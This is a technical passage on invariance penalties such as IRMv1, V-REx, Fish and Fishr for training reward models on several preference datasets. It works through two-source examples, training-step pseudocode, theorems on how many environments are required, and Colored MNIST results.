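With two sources, this is the larger loss plus $\gamma$ times the gap between them. The negative weight extends the difference between the sources beyond what the data contain, hence "extrapolation". V-REx, which the same paper found simpler, more stable and more effective, penalizes the variance of the losses:

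$$\text{V-REx:}\quad \min_r\ \bar L+\beta\,\frac1K\sum_e(L_e-\bar L)^2,\qquad \bar L=\frac1K\sum_eL_e.$$

Unlike group DRO, both methods can prefer a reward model that does worse on every training source, provided that its losses are more equal.

*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance in V-REx with the standard deviation and shows that the result corresponds to minimax REx with a suitable limit on the weights. With two sources, the standard deviation is half the gap between the losses, so the worst loss is the mean plus one standard deviation, and minimax REx is the mean plus $1+2\gamma$ standard deviations. V-REx squares the standard deviation, so small gaps add very little to the objective unless $\beta$ is large.

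### An example with two sources

In this example, two sources have equal size, and in each pair a quality cue and a length cue each favor one of the responses. The quality cue matches the label in 75% of pairs in both sources. The length cue matches it in 90% of pairs in source A and 80% in source B. The first comparison is between reward models that use only one cue and score the response it favors higher by a margin of $b$.

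If the cue agrees with the label in a share $p_e$ of pairs, the loss is

$$L_e(b)=p_e\log(1+e^{-b})+(1-p_e)\log(1+e^{b})=\log(1+e^{-b})+(1-p_e)\,b.$$

Pooled training sees length agree in 85% of pairs, so the best margin is $b=\log(0.85/0.15)=1.735$. For quality it is $\log(0.75/0.25)=1.099$.

| Reward model | Margin $b$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, fitted to the pooled data | 1.735 | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 0.0075 |
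| Length only, refitted under V-REx at $\beta=44.8$ | 0.757 | 0.460 | 0.536 | 0.498 | 0.0014 |
| Quality only | 1.099 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |

Pooled training selects length because length gives a loss of 0.423, compared with 0.562 for the alternative. Minimizing the worst source's loss also selects length, because with $b=\log 4=1.386$ the loss on the worst source, B, is 0.500, which is still below 0.562.

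V-REx gives the quality model no penalty. If we left the length model's margin at 1.735, the two models would tie at $\beta=(0.562-0.423)/0.0075$, or about 18.6. But training can also lower the penalty by shrinking the margin. The losses differ by $0.1b$, so their variance is $(0.05b)^2$ and the length model's objective is

$$\log(1+e^{-b})+0.15\,b+0.0025\,\beta\,b^2.$$

Minimizing over $b$ for each $\beta$ moves the tie to $\beta=44.8$, where the best margin is 0.757 and the objective is $0.498+44.8\times0.00143=0.562$. Above that weight, quality has the lower V-REx objective. Adding the losses instead of averaging them, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* does, doubles the weight at the tie to about 90, while dividing the variance by $K-1$ instead of $K$ halves it from 44.8 to about 22.

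IRMv1 switches from the length model to the quality model at a penalty weight of about 19.5. Its gradient for a single-cue model is $g_e=b(\sigma(b)-p_e)$. At the pooled margin, this is −0.087 on A and +0.087 on B for the length model, and zero on both for the quality model. Shrinking the length model's margin doesn't help much under IRMv1, because a margin of 0.757 is too small for both sources and IRMv1 penalizes that as well.

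The example also shows what extrapolation means. For the length model, the mean loss plus $\kappa$ standard deviations is

$$\log(1+e^{-b})+(0.15+0.05\,\kappa)\,b,$$

which is its loss on an imaginary source where length agrees with the label in $85-5\kappa$ percent of pairs. Pooled training has $\kappa=0$ and the worst-source objective $\kappa=1$, which is source B itself. At $\kappa=2$ length agrees in only 75% of the imaginary pairs and is no better than quality. Minimax REx reaches this point at $\gamma=0.5$, with weights of 1.5 on B and −0.5 on A.

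A real reward model can use both cues at once instead of choosing between them. Suppose the two cues err independently and the reward model adds a contribution from each to the margin. Pooled training then gives length a weight of 1.73 and quality a weight of 1.10, so the model follows length whenever the cues conflict. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports the same behavior using the same percentages with squared error. If length agreed with the label in only 10% of pairs, the pooled predictor would be wrong 90% of the time. Both full IRM and its scalar form use only quality here.

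Under V-REx, the weight on quality stays at 1.10 while the weight on length declines gradually as $\beta$ increases. The length weight falls to 1.10 at $\beta\approx24$, 0.85 at $\beta\approx47$ and 0.20 at $\beta\approx400$. Above $\beta\approx24$, quality decides the pairs where the two cues conflict. The losses on A and B become exactly equal only when length has no weight. The penalty therefore works in this example, but the switch near 45 comes from comparing single-cue models. In practice, a larger $\beta$ removes more of the length cue but never all of it. The result also requires quality to agree with the label equally often in both sources, so it fails if one source has noisier labels.

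### Comparing gradients

Gradient matching looks at how each source would change the model. For preference pairs, the gradient for source $e$ with respect to all the model's weights $\theta$ is

$$G_e=-\mathbb E_e\big[(1-\sigma(m))\,\nabla_\theta m\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta m=\nabla_\theta r(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta r(x,y_l).$$

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward a positive inner product between the gradients of different sources, since a step that helps one source then also helps the other. With two sources, they minimize $\bar L-\gamma\,G_A\cdot G_B$, where $\gamma$ now sets the strength of the reward. (MORE, a method for training reward models on several datasets, uses gradients to reweight the sources instead.)

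Minimizing this objective directly requires second derivatives, which are very expensive for a large language model. Fish, their approximation, avoids them:

1. Copy the model.
2. Take one ordinary gradient step on the copy for each source, in random order, with step size $\alpha$.
3. Move the original model part of the way towards the copy.

The order of the steps matters slightly, because the second one starts from where the first ended. If A comes first, the gradient for B at the new point is approximately $G_B-\alpha H_BG_A$, where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B. Averaged over both orders, the copy moves by

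$$-\alpha(G_A+G_B)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta(G_A\cdot G_B).$$

The first term is ordinary training on both sources, and the second increases the inner product. Fish therefore needs about as many gradient computations as pooled training on the same pairs. It also needs memory for a second copy of the weights, which takes 16 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. The steps for different sources can't run in parallel.

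The inner product is only an indirect test of invariance. In the two-source example, the derivative of the length model's loss with respect to $b$ is $\sigma(b)-p_e$, which is −0.4 on A and −0.3 on B at the start of training, when $b=0$. The product is positive because relying more on length would lower the loss on both sources, and at 0.12 it is larger than the 0.0625 for quality. The derivatives have opposite signs only near the pooled optimum, where they are −0.05 on A and +0.05 on B. The objective also rewards large gradients, which a poorly fitted model has.

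Shi and colleagues used the normalized inner product in training on a small linear problem. Pooled training reached 97% accuracy on the training sources and 57% on a new one, while their objective and Fish each reached 93% on both, with much smaller weights on all the useful features. They also report that the normalized inner product rose during training with Fish and fell during pooled training. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports conflicting results on two image collections. The angles between Fish's gradient and those of the individual domains fluctuated considerably, and the domains' gradients were less correlated than under pooled training.

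Fishr compares the spread of the gradients within each source. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for a single preference pair, and let $v_e$ contain the variance of each of its components over the pairs in source $e$. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, add the penalty

$$\frac1K\sum_e\lVert v_e-\bar v\rVert^2,\qquad \bar v=\frac1K\sum_ev_e.$$

At the end of training, the average gradient may be near zero in every source while individual gradients still differ. Their variance approximates the curvature of the loss. If the curvature is similar across sources, a small change to the weights that barely raises the loss on one source won't raise it much on another. Gradients also get larger as the loss grows, so matching their variance tends to match the losses too.

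Storing a separate gradient for each of 64 pairs in a model with 8 billion weights would take about a terabyte. Ramé and colleagues reduce the cost by using only the gradients of the final classifier. In a reward model, the corresponding part is the reward head, where the gradient for a pair has a simple form:

$$g_i=-(1-\sigma(m_i))\,d_i.$$

The forward pass already computes the two hidden states, so their difference, $d_i$, is easy to get. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the differences for 64 pairs contain 262,144 numbers in total. With the same shortcut, the inner product in Shi and colleagues' original objective takes little compute, because the head's gradient has an explicit formula and ordinary backpropagation can carry the penalty into the language model.

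Fishr loses part of its penalty when it is applied to preference pairs. In a classifier, the part of the penalty for the final layer's bias is exactly the difference in squared error between environments, so it acts much like V-REx. In a reward model, the bias adds the same number to both scores and cancels, so its gradient is zero for every pair.

Using only the head also lets the model lower the penalty without changing its rewards, the problem that led Arjovsky and colleagues to fix their classifier. In the two-source example, let the hidden state represent length as $+1$ or $-1$. The variance of the head's gradient is then $p_e(1-p_e)$, or 0.09 on A and 0.16 on B, whatever weight the head gives to length. The language model can lower the penalty by representing length with a smaller number, and the head can keep the rewards the same by using a larger weight. Freezing the head prevents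 it from compensating in this way.

### One training step

The step below works for IRMv1 or V-REx. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss for every source and omits the rating gaps that UltraRM subtracts from the margin.

```
given: reward model r, sources 1..K, penalty weight beta,
       warm-up length T, current step t

for each source e:
    draw 2n preference pairs from e; split them into halves 1 and 2
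    for each half j:
        m      = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)        # one margin per pair
        L[e,j] = mean( -log(sigmoid(m)) )
        g[e,j] = -mean( (1 - sigmoid(m)) * m )

fit = mean of L[e,j] over all sources and halves

if method is IRMv1:
    penalty = mean over e of  g[e,1] * g[e,2]
if method is V-REx:
    A1 = mean over e of L[e,1];  A2 = mean over e of L[e,2]
    penalty = mean over e of  (L[e,1] - A1) * (L[e,2] - A2)

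weight = 0 if t < T, otherwise beta
update r with the gradient of  fit + weight * penalty
```

Drawing the same number of pairs from each source stops the largest from dominating, but repeats pairs from the smaller ones. If SHP's subreddits were the environments, training would go through the smallest about 21 times for each pass through the largest. Pooled training weights sources by size by default, so it needs the same balanced batches for a fair comparison.

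The two halves correct for sampling noise. The square of a noisy average is, on average, larger than the square of the true value, even when the true value is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply gradients from two independent batches, and the same method works for V-REx. In the two-source example with 32 pairs per source, the quality-only model's losses differ by chance, and their variance averages 0.0035 although the true value is 0. At a weight of 45, this adds 0.16 to the objective, more than the 0.14 by which quality's loss exceeds length's. The noise grows with the square of the margin, so an uncorrected penalty also pushes all margins towards zero. Multiplying the estimates from the two halves gives the right value on average, though the product can be negative in a single step.

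The warm-up also guards against small margins. Before the reward model has learned anything useful, the easiest way to keep the penalty at zero is to keep all rewards equal. Leaving the penalty out for the first $T$ steps lets the model learn some predictive features. Both $T$ and $\beta$ need tuning, and tuning them on held-out pairs from the training sources will favor values that let the model keep using the length cue.

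None of these penalties helps once the reward model has memorized its training pairs. Sagawa and Hashimoto found this for group DRO. A large network can fit all its training data, so the average and worst-group losses both vanish, and the poor results appear only on new examples. They needed strong regularization or early stopping, which raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. The same reasoning applies to IRMv1 and V-REx, because a pair with a large positive margin contributes almost nothing to the loss or to $g_e$. A single pass through the data avoids most of the problem, since each loss is computed before the reward model has trained on that pair. However, balanced batches repeat pairs from the small sources unless training discards most of the data from the large ones.

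## How many environments the theorems require

An invariance penalty of zero is informative only if it implies that the reward model has stopped using spurious features. With a single environment, any well-fitted model has zero penalty. Each additional environment rules out some of the wrong models, and several theorems give the number needed to rule out all of them. For linear models, this is roughly the number of spurious directions in the representation, and preference data may well have more of these than there are datasets to use as environments. Most of the theorems assume unlimited data from each environment, so they don't account for sampling noise.

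### The linear theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues assume that a numerical target depends linearly on some hidden causes $Z_1$, plus noise that is independent of them:

$$Y=\gamma\cdot Z_1+\varepsilon,\qquad X=S(Z_1,Z_2).$$

The model sees only $X$, a list of $d$ numbers in which an unknown matrix $S$ has mixed the causes with other variables $Z_2$. These may be correlated with the noise in any way, which makes them spurious predictors of $Y$. The representation is a matrix $\Phi$ of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent directions of $X$ and discards the other $d-r$. The theorem says that a predictor built on $\Phi$ that is optimal in every training environment is also optimal in every other environment, provided that more than

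$$d-r+\frac dr$$

training environments lie in "linear general position".

For a reward model, $d$ could be the length of the hidden state, say 4,096. If the representation must discard 10 spurious directions, then $r=4{,}086$ and the formula gives 11.002, so the theorem requires 12 environments. A representation that keeps only 10 directions would need 4,496 environments. IRMv1 tests a single number, the reward, so $r=1$ and the count rises to 8,192. The fewer directions a representation keeps, the more easily a wrong predictor can appear optimal in every environment by chance.

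The proof compares the predictor's weights $v$ with the correct weights $v^*$. If the predictor is optimal in environment $e$, then $\Phi q_e=0$, where

$$q_e=\mathbb E_e[XX^\top](v-v^*)-\mathbb E_e[X\varepsilon].$$

Every $q_e$ must therefore lie in the span of the $d-r$ discarded directions. General position means that for any $v \neq v^*$ the $q_e$ span more than $d-r$ dimensions, so $v$ must equal $v^*$.

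The term $d/r$ comes from counting equations. With $m$ environments, the first $d-r$ vectors can span the discarded space, and each of the remaining $m-(d-r)$ must then satisfy $r$ equations to lie in it. A wrong predictor has $d$ adjustable weights, so there are more equations than weights once $r(m-d+r) > d$, which rearranges to $m > d - r + d/r$.

General position is a weak requirement. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that almost all sets of covariance matrices satisfy it, and *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) describes it as ruling out only collinear environments. But it depends on the directions in which environments differ, not on how far apart they are, so two sources that differ by a thousandth of a percentage point can meet it as well as two that differ by thirty percentage points.

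The theorem also doesn't cover preference labels directly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that randomly flipping a two-valued label is not the same as adding independent noise to a number. Arjovsky and colleagues call their own count of required environments pessimistic, because two were often enough in their experiments. They tried to find a version of the theorem for nonlinear models and could not.

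### What goes wrong with fewer

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that a number of this order is necessary as well as sufficient. In their data model, a label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and comes with $d_c$ real features and $d_e$ spurious ones:

$$z_c\sim N(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim N(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e).$$

The mean and variance of the real features are the same in every environment, while those of the spurious features vary. The function $f$ scrambles the features without losing information. This model suits preference pairs fairly well, although the normal distributions are still an assumption. If $y$ records which response won and the features are differences between the two responses, swapping the responses flips the signs of both $y$ and the features, so the means are automatically $+\mu$ and $-\mu$.

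When $f$ is linear and there are more than $d_e$ environments, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM condition uses no spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, and linearly independent means, some representation uses spurious features, satisfies the condition exactly and has a lower loss than the best predictor based on the real features. Minimizing the IRM objective then gives the wrong solution, even with perfect optimization and unlimited data. For 10 spurious dimensions, this result requires 11 environments, while the earlier theorem requires 12.

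The failure comes from adding spurious features together. In this model, the best weight on a feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. IRM accepts a combination $p\cdot z_e$ if that ratio is the same in every environment, which requires

$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every } e,$$

where $p$ has length 1 and $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. Each environment contributes one linear equation, and $p$ supplies $d_e$ unknowns, so a solution exists until the equations outnumber the unknowns.

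Suppose length and confident tone are both spurious cues with variance 1. In source A, length has mean 0.9 and tone has mean 0.3. In source B, the means are swapped. Each cue's mean differs between the sources, so IRM would reject either cue on its own. Their sum, rescaled to variance 1, has mean 0.85 in both sources, so its best weight is 1.70 in both. The table adds a quality feature that ranks 75% of pairs correctly everywhere.

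| Reward model | Accuracy on A and B | Accuracy where both cues reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 75% | 75% |
| Sum of length and tone only | 80% | 20% |
| Quality plus the sum | 86% | 40% |

All three satisfy the IRM condition, and the last has the lowest training loss. The V-REx penalty is also zero, since the losses on A and B are equal. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and to the version that penalizes the standard deviation. They also prove that a predictor like the one in the second row, which uses only spurious features, can beat the correct predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough.

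A third source in which both cues have mean 0.9 would show that the sum is not invariant, because the best weight on the sum there is 2.55. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples of the same effect. With two environments, two sets of features appear invariant, and one set contains the other. Adding a third environment rules out one of them. The remaining set is the larger one in some examples and the smaller one in others, so a rule such as "keep as few features as possible" cannot replace the third environment.

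### Invariant on the training data only

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies the IRM penalty during training but behaves on new data like a predictor trained on pooled data. The construction relies on the fact that nearly all examples from a high-dimensional normal distribution lie at about the same distance from the mean, which is $\sqrt{d_e}$ when the variance is 1.

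Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon$ slightly above 1, around each mean of the spurious features in the training environments. Inside the balls, the representation passes on only the real features. Outside, it passes on everything, and the classifier on top has the weights that pooled training would choose. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

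$p_\epsilon$ is less than 3 in 100 trillion with 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=1.5$. The penalty is proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$, so no realistic dataset could reveal the problem. If the spurious features in a new environment have means far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls and the model uses the spurious features. If their correlation with the label has also reversed strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%.

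The bound depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With 10 spurious dimensions and the same $\epsilon$, it is 73%, which is too weak to rule anything out. The theorem also proves only that such a predictor exists and scores well. There is no obvious reason why gradient descent would find a representation that switches at the edge of a ball.

But preference data make a milder version plausible. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* observes that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorize them. A Reddit answer about baking and a chatbot's reply to a hostile question are easy to tell apart. A large reward model could recognize the source from the text, adjust its use of length to that source, and satisfy the penalty without learning anything that carries over to a new source. Sources that covered the whole range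 of likely shifts would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that pooled training should then do well too.

### A failure that more environments do not cure

The theorems so far apply to full IRM, or to linear models for which IRM's scalar form is adequate. A model trained with the scalar form can still rely on a spurious cue, however many environments there are. This happens in the example from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* where IRMv1 did worse than pooled training.

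The label and both cues take the values $\pm1$. Write $\alpha=0.1$ for the share of cases in which the real cue disagrees with the label, and $\beta$ for the spurious cue's share, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. Let $a$ be the size of the prediction when the cues agree, and $b$ the prediction in favor of the real cue when they conflict. With squared error, the gradient with respect to the scale is zero when

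$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b.$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$. If the equation holds for two values of $\beta$, it holds for all of them, so a third environment adds no constraint, and neither does a thousandth. Four solutions remain:

| $a$ | $b$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Ignores both cues |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Uses only the real cue |
| 0.956 | 0.294 | Uses both, and is much less sure when they conflict |
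| 0.294 | 0.956 | Uses both, and is surer when they conflict |

Full IRM allows only the first two solutions. The scalar form allows all four and selects the one with the lowest training loss, which here is the third. Raising the penalty weight increases reliance on the spurious cue, because it moves the solution from the pooled one towards the third. Extra environments help only if they bring the average agreement between the spurious cue and the label to between 29% and 71%. Adding one source in which the cue reverses helps more than adding any number in which it stays strong.

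How far does this apply to reward models? A margin changes sign when the two responses swap places, so the predictors in the table already have the right form. Repeating the calculation with the Bradley–Terry loss shows that the two false solutions exist only if

$$(1-2\alpha)\,\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}>2,$$

which means $\alpha<0.083$. The real cue has to match the label in more than 91.7% of pairs. The failure that the paper reports for this loss fits, because the real cue there matches in 95% of cases. Human preference labels, such as those in HH-RLHF, are usually much noisier. This exact failure is therefore a danger mainly in sources with very clean labels. A real reward model has far more than two values to adjust, however, and may have other false solutions at lower rates of agreement.

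### Sources that are too similar

The penalty also weakens when environments differ only slightly. In the earlier two-source example, length matched the label in 90% of pairs in source A and 80% in source B, and IRMv1 switched from length to quality at a penalty weight of about 20. If the figure for source B were 88%, the squared gradients would be about 17 times smaller, and the switch would come at a weight of about 500.

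Such a small difference is also hard to measure. To separate 90% from 80% by two standard errors takes about 100 pairs from each source. To separate 90% from 88% takes nearly 2,000, and that is for one known cue. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, derive a general version of this trade-off. They measure the diversity of the environments by a separation parameter $\gamma$, and under their assumptions the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

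$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of invariant dimensions and $|\mathcal E|$ the number of environments. Halving the separation quadruples the data required. Multiplying by $|\mathcal E|$ gives the total over all environments, which depends on $\gamma$ but not on the number of environments. Cutting a dataset into twice as many pieces therefore gains nothing in this model unless the pieces differ more.

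Zhou and colleagues also describe problems with a single invariant dimension. Exhaustive search can solve these problems with a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can, assuming that a related search problem is hard. Even when there are enough good environments to determine the answer, there may be no practical training method that can find it.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that a low training loss is enough to make the IRMv1 penalty small. If the losses over all environments add up to at most $\delta$, then

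$$g_e^2\le 2L\delta\quad\text{for every } e,$$

where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change with the scale. The reason is that a loss with a steep slope and limited curvature would soon fall below zero if the scale moved downhill, and losses cannot be negative. A model that reaches a very low loss through spurious features therefore passes the test automatically. Yoshida and Slavakis interpret this as a weakness when training environments are highly similar, since a spurious feature can then give a low loss in all of them. Similarity is not a condition of the theorem, though, and only the low loss enters the proof.

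For preference data, the bound is usually too loose to matter. For the length-only model in the two-source example, it allows a squared gradient of up to 1.27, while the actual value is 0.0075. Noisy labels keep the Bradley–Terry loss well above zero until the reward model starts to memorize its pairs.

By contrast, a very strict penalty can rule out even the real cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* takes three environments in which the real cue matches the label in exactly 75% of cases, then changes the shares to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% to imitate sampling error, with similarly small changes to the spurious cue. The only predictor that still satisfies the exact scalar condition ignores both cues. Each added source adds an equation that noise can break, so the penalty has to stay soft, which allows some use of spurious features. Real differences in label noise between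 datasets would have the same effect as sampling error, but more data would not remove them.

### More favorable results

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how much data IRM and pooled training need. If the probability of a label given the full input is the same in every environment, both methods converge on the correct predictor, and for large model classes their data requirements differ only by a constant. If the input contains effects of the label, or a hidden factor influences both the input and the label, pooled training stays biased even with infinite data. IRM gets within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the correct weights with a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the slack allowed in the penalty.

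This advantage requires many environments, because the result uses general position with $r=1$, which takes 8,192 environments for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. If the target is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the causes, the requirement grows like $d^p$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. For $p=2$, that is about 17 million environments.

Preference labels, like other human labels, seem closer to the case where neither method outperforms the other. That result assumes that every environment covers the whole input space and that the model class contains the correct function. Preference datasets clearly fail the first condition. A dataset's instructions or choice of annotators could also be a hidden factor that affects both the texts and the labels. But these differences may change the labeling rule itself, in which case IRM loses its guarantee too.

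*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives conditions under which two environments suffice for full IRM. Inputs and labels must take finitely many values, and the probabilities must be analytic functions of parameters that describe the environment. Analytic functions are so smooth that their behavior in any small region determines them everywhere, so a relationship that varies at all will differ between almost any two environments. Continuity is not enough, even with infinitely many training environments, because the probabilities could start to vary just outside the observed range. For the scalar form, the proof requires a continuous range of environments. A new preference dataset is not guaranteed to continue a smooth pattern set by the existing ones.

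Another way to need fewer environments is to assume more about the real features. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, keep the linear model with normal distributions but let each environment have its own random pattern of correlations among the spurious features. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Divide the environments into small groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of directions whose covariances, given the label, are the same in every environment of the group.
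3. Discard the other directions and repeat with the next group, until only as many directions remain as there are real features.

The real features always match, so every round keeps them. Because the spurious correlations are random, directions that match within one group of environments are unlikely to match in a new group, and each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious directions. The number of environments needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. With about 4,000 spurious dimensions, the method would take a dozen rounds. If every round used three environments, as the proof does in the last round, that would be 36 environments instead of more than 4,000. With 10 spurious dimensions, the saving mostly disappears.

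Pooled training and IRM do not benefit from the extra randomness. For IRM, Chen and colleagues show that when a predictor uses only spurious features, each environment restricts its weights to an ellipsoid through zero. Such ellipsoids generally meet in an even number of points. Zero is one of them, so if there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, they must also meet at a nonzero point, which gives a purely spurious predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint.

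The algorithm requires the real features to have the same distribution given the label in every environment, whereas IRM requires the label to have the same distribution given the features. Preference data are likely to violate the algorithm's stronger condition. In HH-RLHF's later stages, for example, the typical difference in quality between winner and loser probably shrank. Feature matching would then discard quality as unstable, even if annotators judged it by the same rule throughout. Chen and colleagues also mention a simpler but very brittle algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, which suggests that the number required depends heavily on the assumptions.

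*Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that a logarithmic number of environments is enough for a harder task, recovering all the hidden causal variables and the links between them. Its environments come from interventions that each change several unknown variables. No method could succeed with a number of environments that grows more slowly, even if the hidden variables were visible. Preference datasets also differ in many ways at once, but nobody designed them as interventions on a common system.

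### The environments that preference data offer

The table applies the two linear thresholds to existing divisions of preference data. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it shows the largest number of spurious directions at which each division meets each threshold.

| Division | Environments | By $d-r+d/r$ | By $E>d_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness stages of HH-RLHF | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sources of the UltraRM mixture | 4 | 2 | 3 |
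| Prompt collections in UltraFeedback | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| A public mixture of typical size | about 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Subreddits in SHP | 18 | 16 | 17 |

Eight datasets would be enough if the spurious features were length, flattery, tone and two or three others, each taking up one direction, but there are probably more directions than that. Reward models trained on the PRISM dataset also learned the writing styles of its 21 language models, and distinguishing those styles can take up to 20 directions. In the construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM can still use 13 of 20 spurious directions when there are eight environments.

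Splitting datasets by topic or batch quickly raises the number in the second column, but the theorems need environments that differ in new directions. If one environment is a mixture of two others, its $q_e$ is a weighted average of theirs, so it adds no dimension and rules out nothing. SHP's 18 subreddits could constrain little more than one direction if they differ mainly in how much their users like long answers. Sampling noise would still make them appear to differ in the other directions, so general position would seem to hold, but the penalty would be fitting noise. The smallest subreddit has barely enough pairs to detect a difference of two percentage points in a single cue.

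These counts are a loose guide to fine-tuned language models. They come closest to describing a reward model that trains only a linear head on top of a frozen language model. Fine-tuning changes the hidden state, so neither $d$ nor the number of spurious directions is fixed in advance. A model with billions of adjustable weights also has more ways to satisfy a penalty than the linear theorems allow, which suggests the true requirement could be higher.

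The number of environments needed in practice could also be lower. The impossibility results concern the best solution to the objective, and a short fine-tuning run starts from a pretrained model and may never get near that solution. Pretraining may also have already made the real reasons for preference easy to learn. Still, the theorems show that a low penalty on eight datasets is weak evidence of invariance, so claims for these methods have to rest on accuracy on sources not used in training.

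## Controlled tests of invariant learning on images and text

The clearest measurements of accuracy on unseen environments come from datasets to which researchers added a spurious feature. They choose how strongly the feature predicts the label in each environment and can reverse the correlation in the test data. Invariant training has beaten pooled training by wide margins in these tests, but the advantage mostly disappears on datasets without an added feature.

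### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a test of IRM in three steps:

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label in 25% of images, so that the shape of the digit predicts it only 75% of the time.
3. Color each image red or green. The color matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

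The training percentages match those in the earlier two-source example, with shape replacing quality and color replacing length. The table combines the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues reported with those that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* added for V-REx and for minimizing the loss in the worst environment.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
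|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Worst-environment loss | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Pooled training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

The model trained on pooled data mostly learned to use color. Compared with it, IRMv1 and V-REx were about 16 percentage points less accurate on the training environments but about 50 points more accurate on the test environment, where they came within 4 to 6 points of a model trained without color. Minimizing the worst loss across the training environments barely helped, as we would expect when the spurious cue is useful in both.

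Two environments are enough here partly because there is only one spurious feature, and the linear theorems require one more environment than there are spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that two suffice whenever a predictor must use only the real cause to have the same relationship with the label in both environments. Their IRM model was not perfectly invariant, however. Its most extreme outputs had a slightly different relationship with the label in each environment, which they attribute to the small number of images with such outputs.

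The size of the gain depends on the reversed test environment. A model that predicts from color is right whenever color matches the label, so it beats even a perfect shape model in any new environment where color and label match more than 75% of the time. Choosing settings is also a problem, because a developer preparing for an unknown source has no test set to tune on. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* marks some results in its table as tuned on the test set, and its V-REx runs reused IRM's settings.

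In the same paper, both methods were very sensitive to when the penalty started. The best time was after about 100 passes through the data, when the model had learned useful features but had not yet begun to memorize images. Starting earlier pushed the model towards a constant prediction, while starting much later had little effect because both penalties shrink once the network has memorized its training data. The paper proposes raising the penalty when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to grow, which requires no test data. But this rule is based on runs on Colored MNIST, and the paper leaves testing it on another task to future work.

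### When environments differ in other ways

In Colored MNIST, the two training environments contain the same mix of digits and the same amount of label noise. Preference datasets differ in their prompts, writers and annotators, so two variations of Colored MNIST from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* are more informative about them.

The first variation changed the inputs as well as the strength of the color cue. The training environments differed in how many images came from each class, which digits they contained, or which shades of red and green they used. V-REx beat IRM in all three cases. To check whether poor settings explained the difference, the researchers tried 340 random combinations for each degree of imbalance. Where the imbalance was strong, IRM never did better than chance, and V-REx did better than chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in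 the three cases.

The second variation changed the noise in the target, and here V-REx did badly. Suppose $X_1$ causes $Y$ with weight $w$, $Y$ causes $X_2$ with weight $v$, and the model predicts $Y$ as $aX_1+bX_2$. With independent noise of variance $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ in the three variables, the expected squared error is

$$\big(a+w(bv-1)\big)^2\sigma_1^2+(bv-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2.$$

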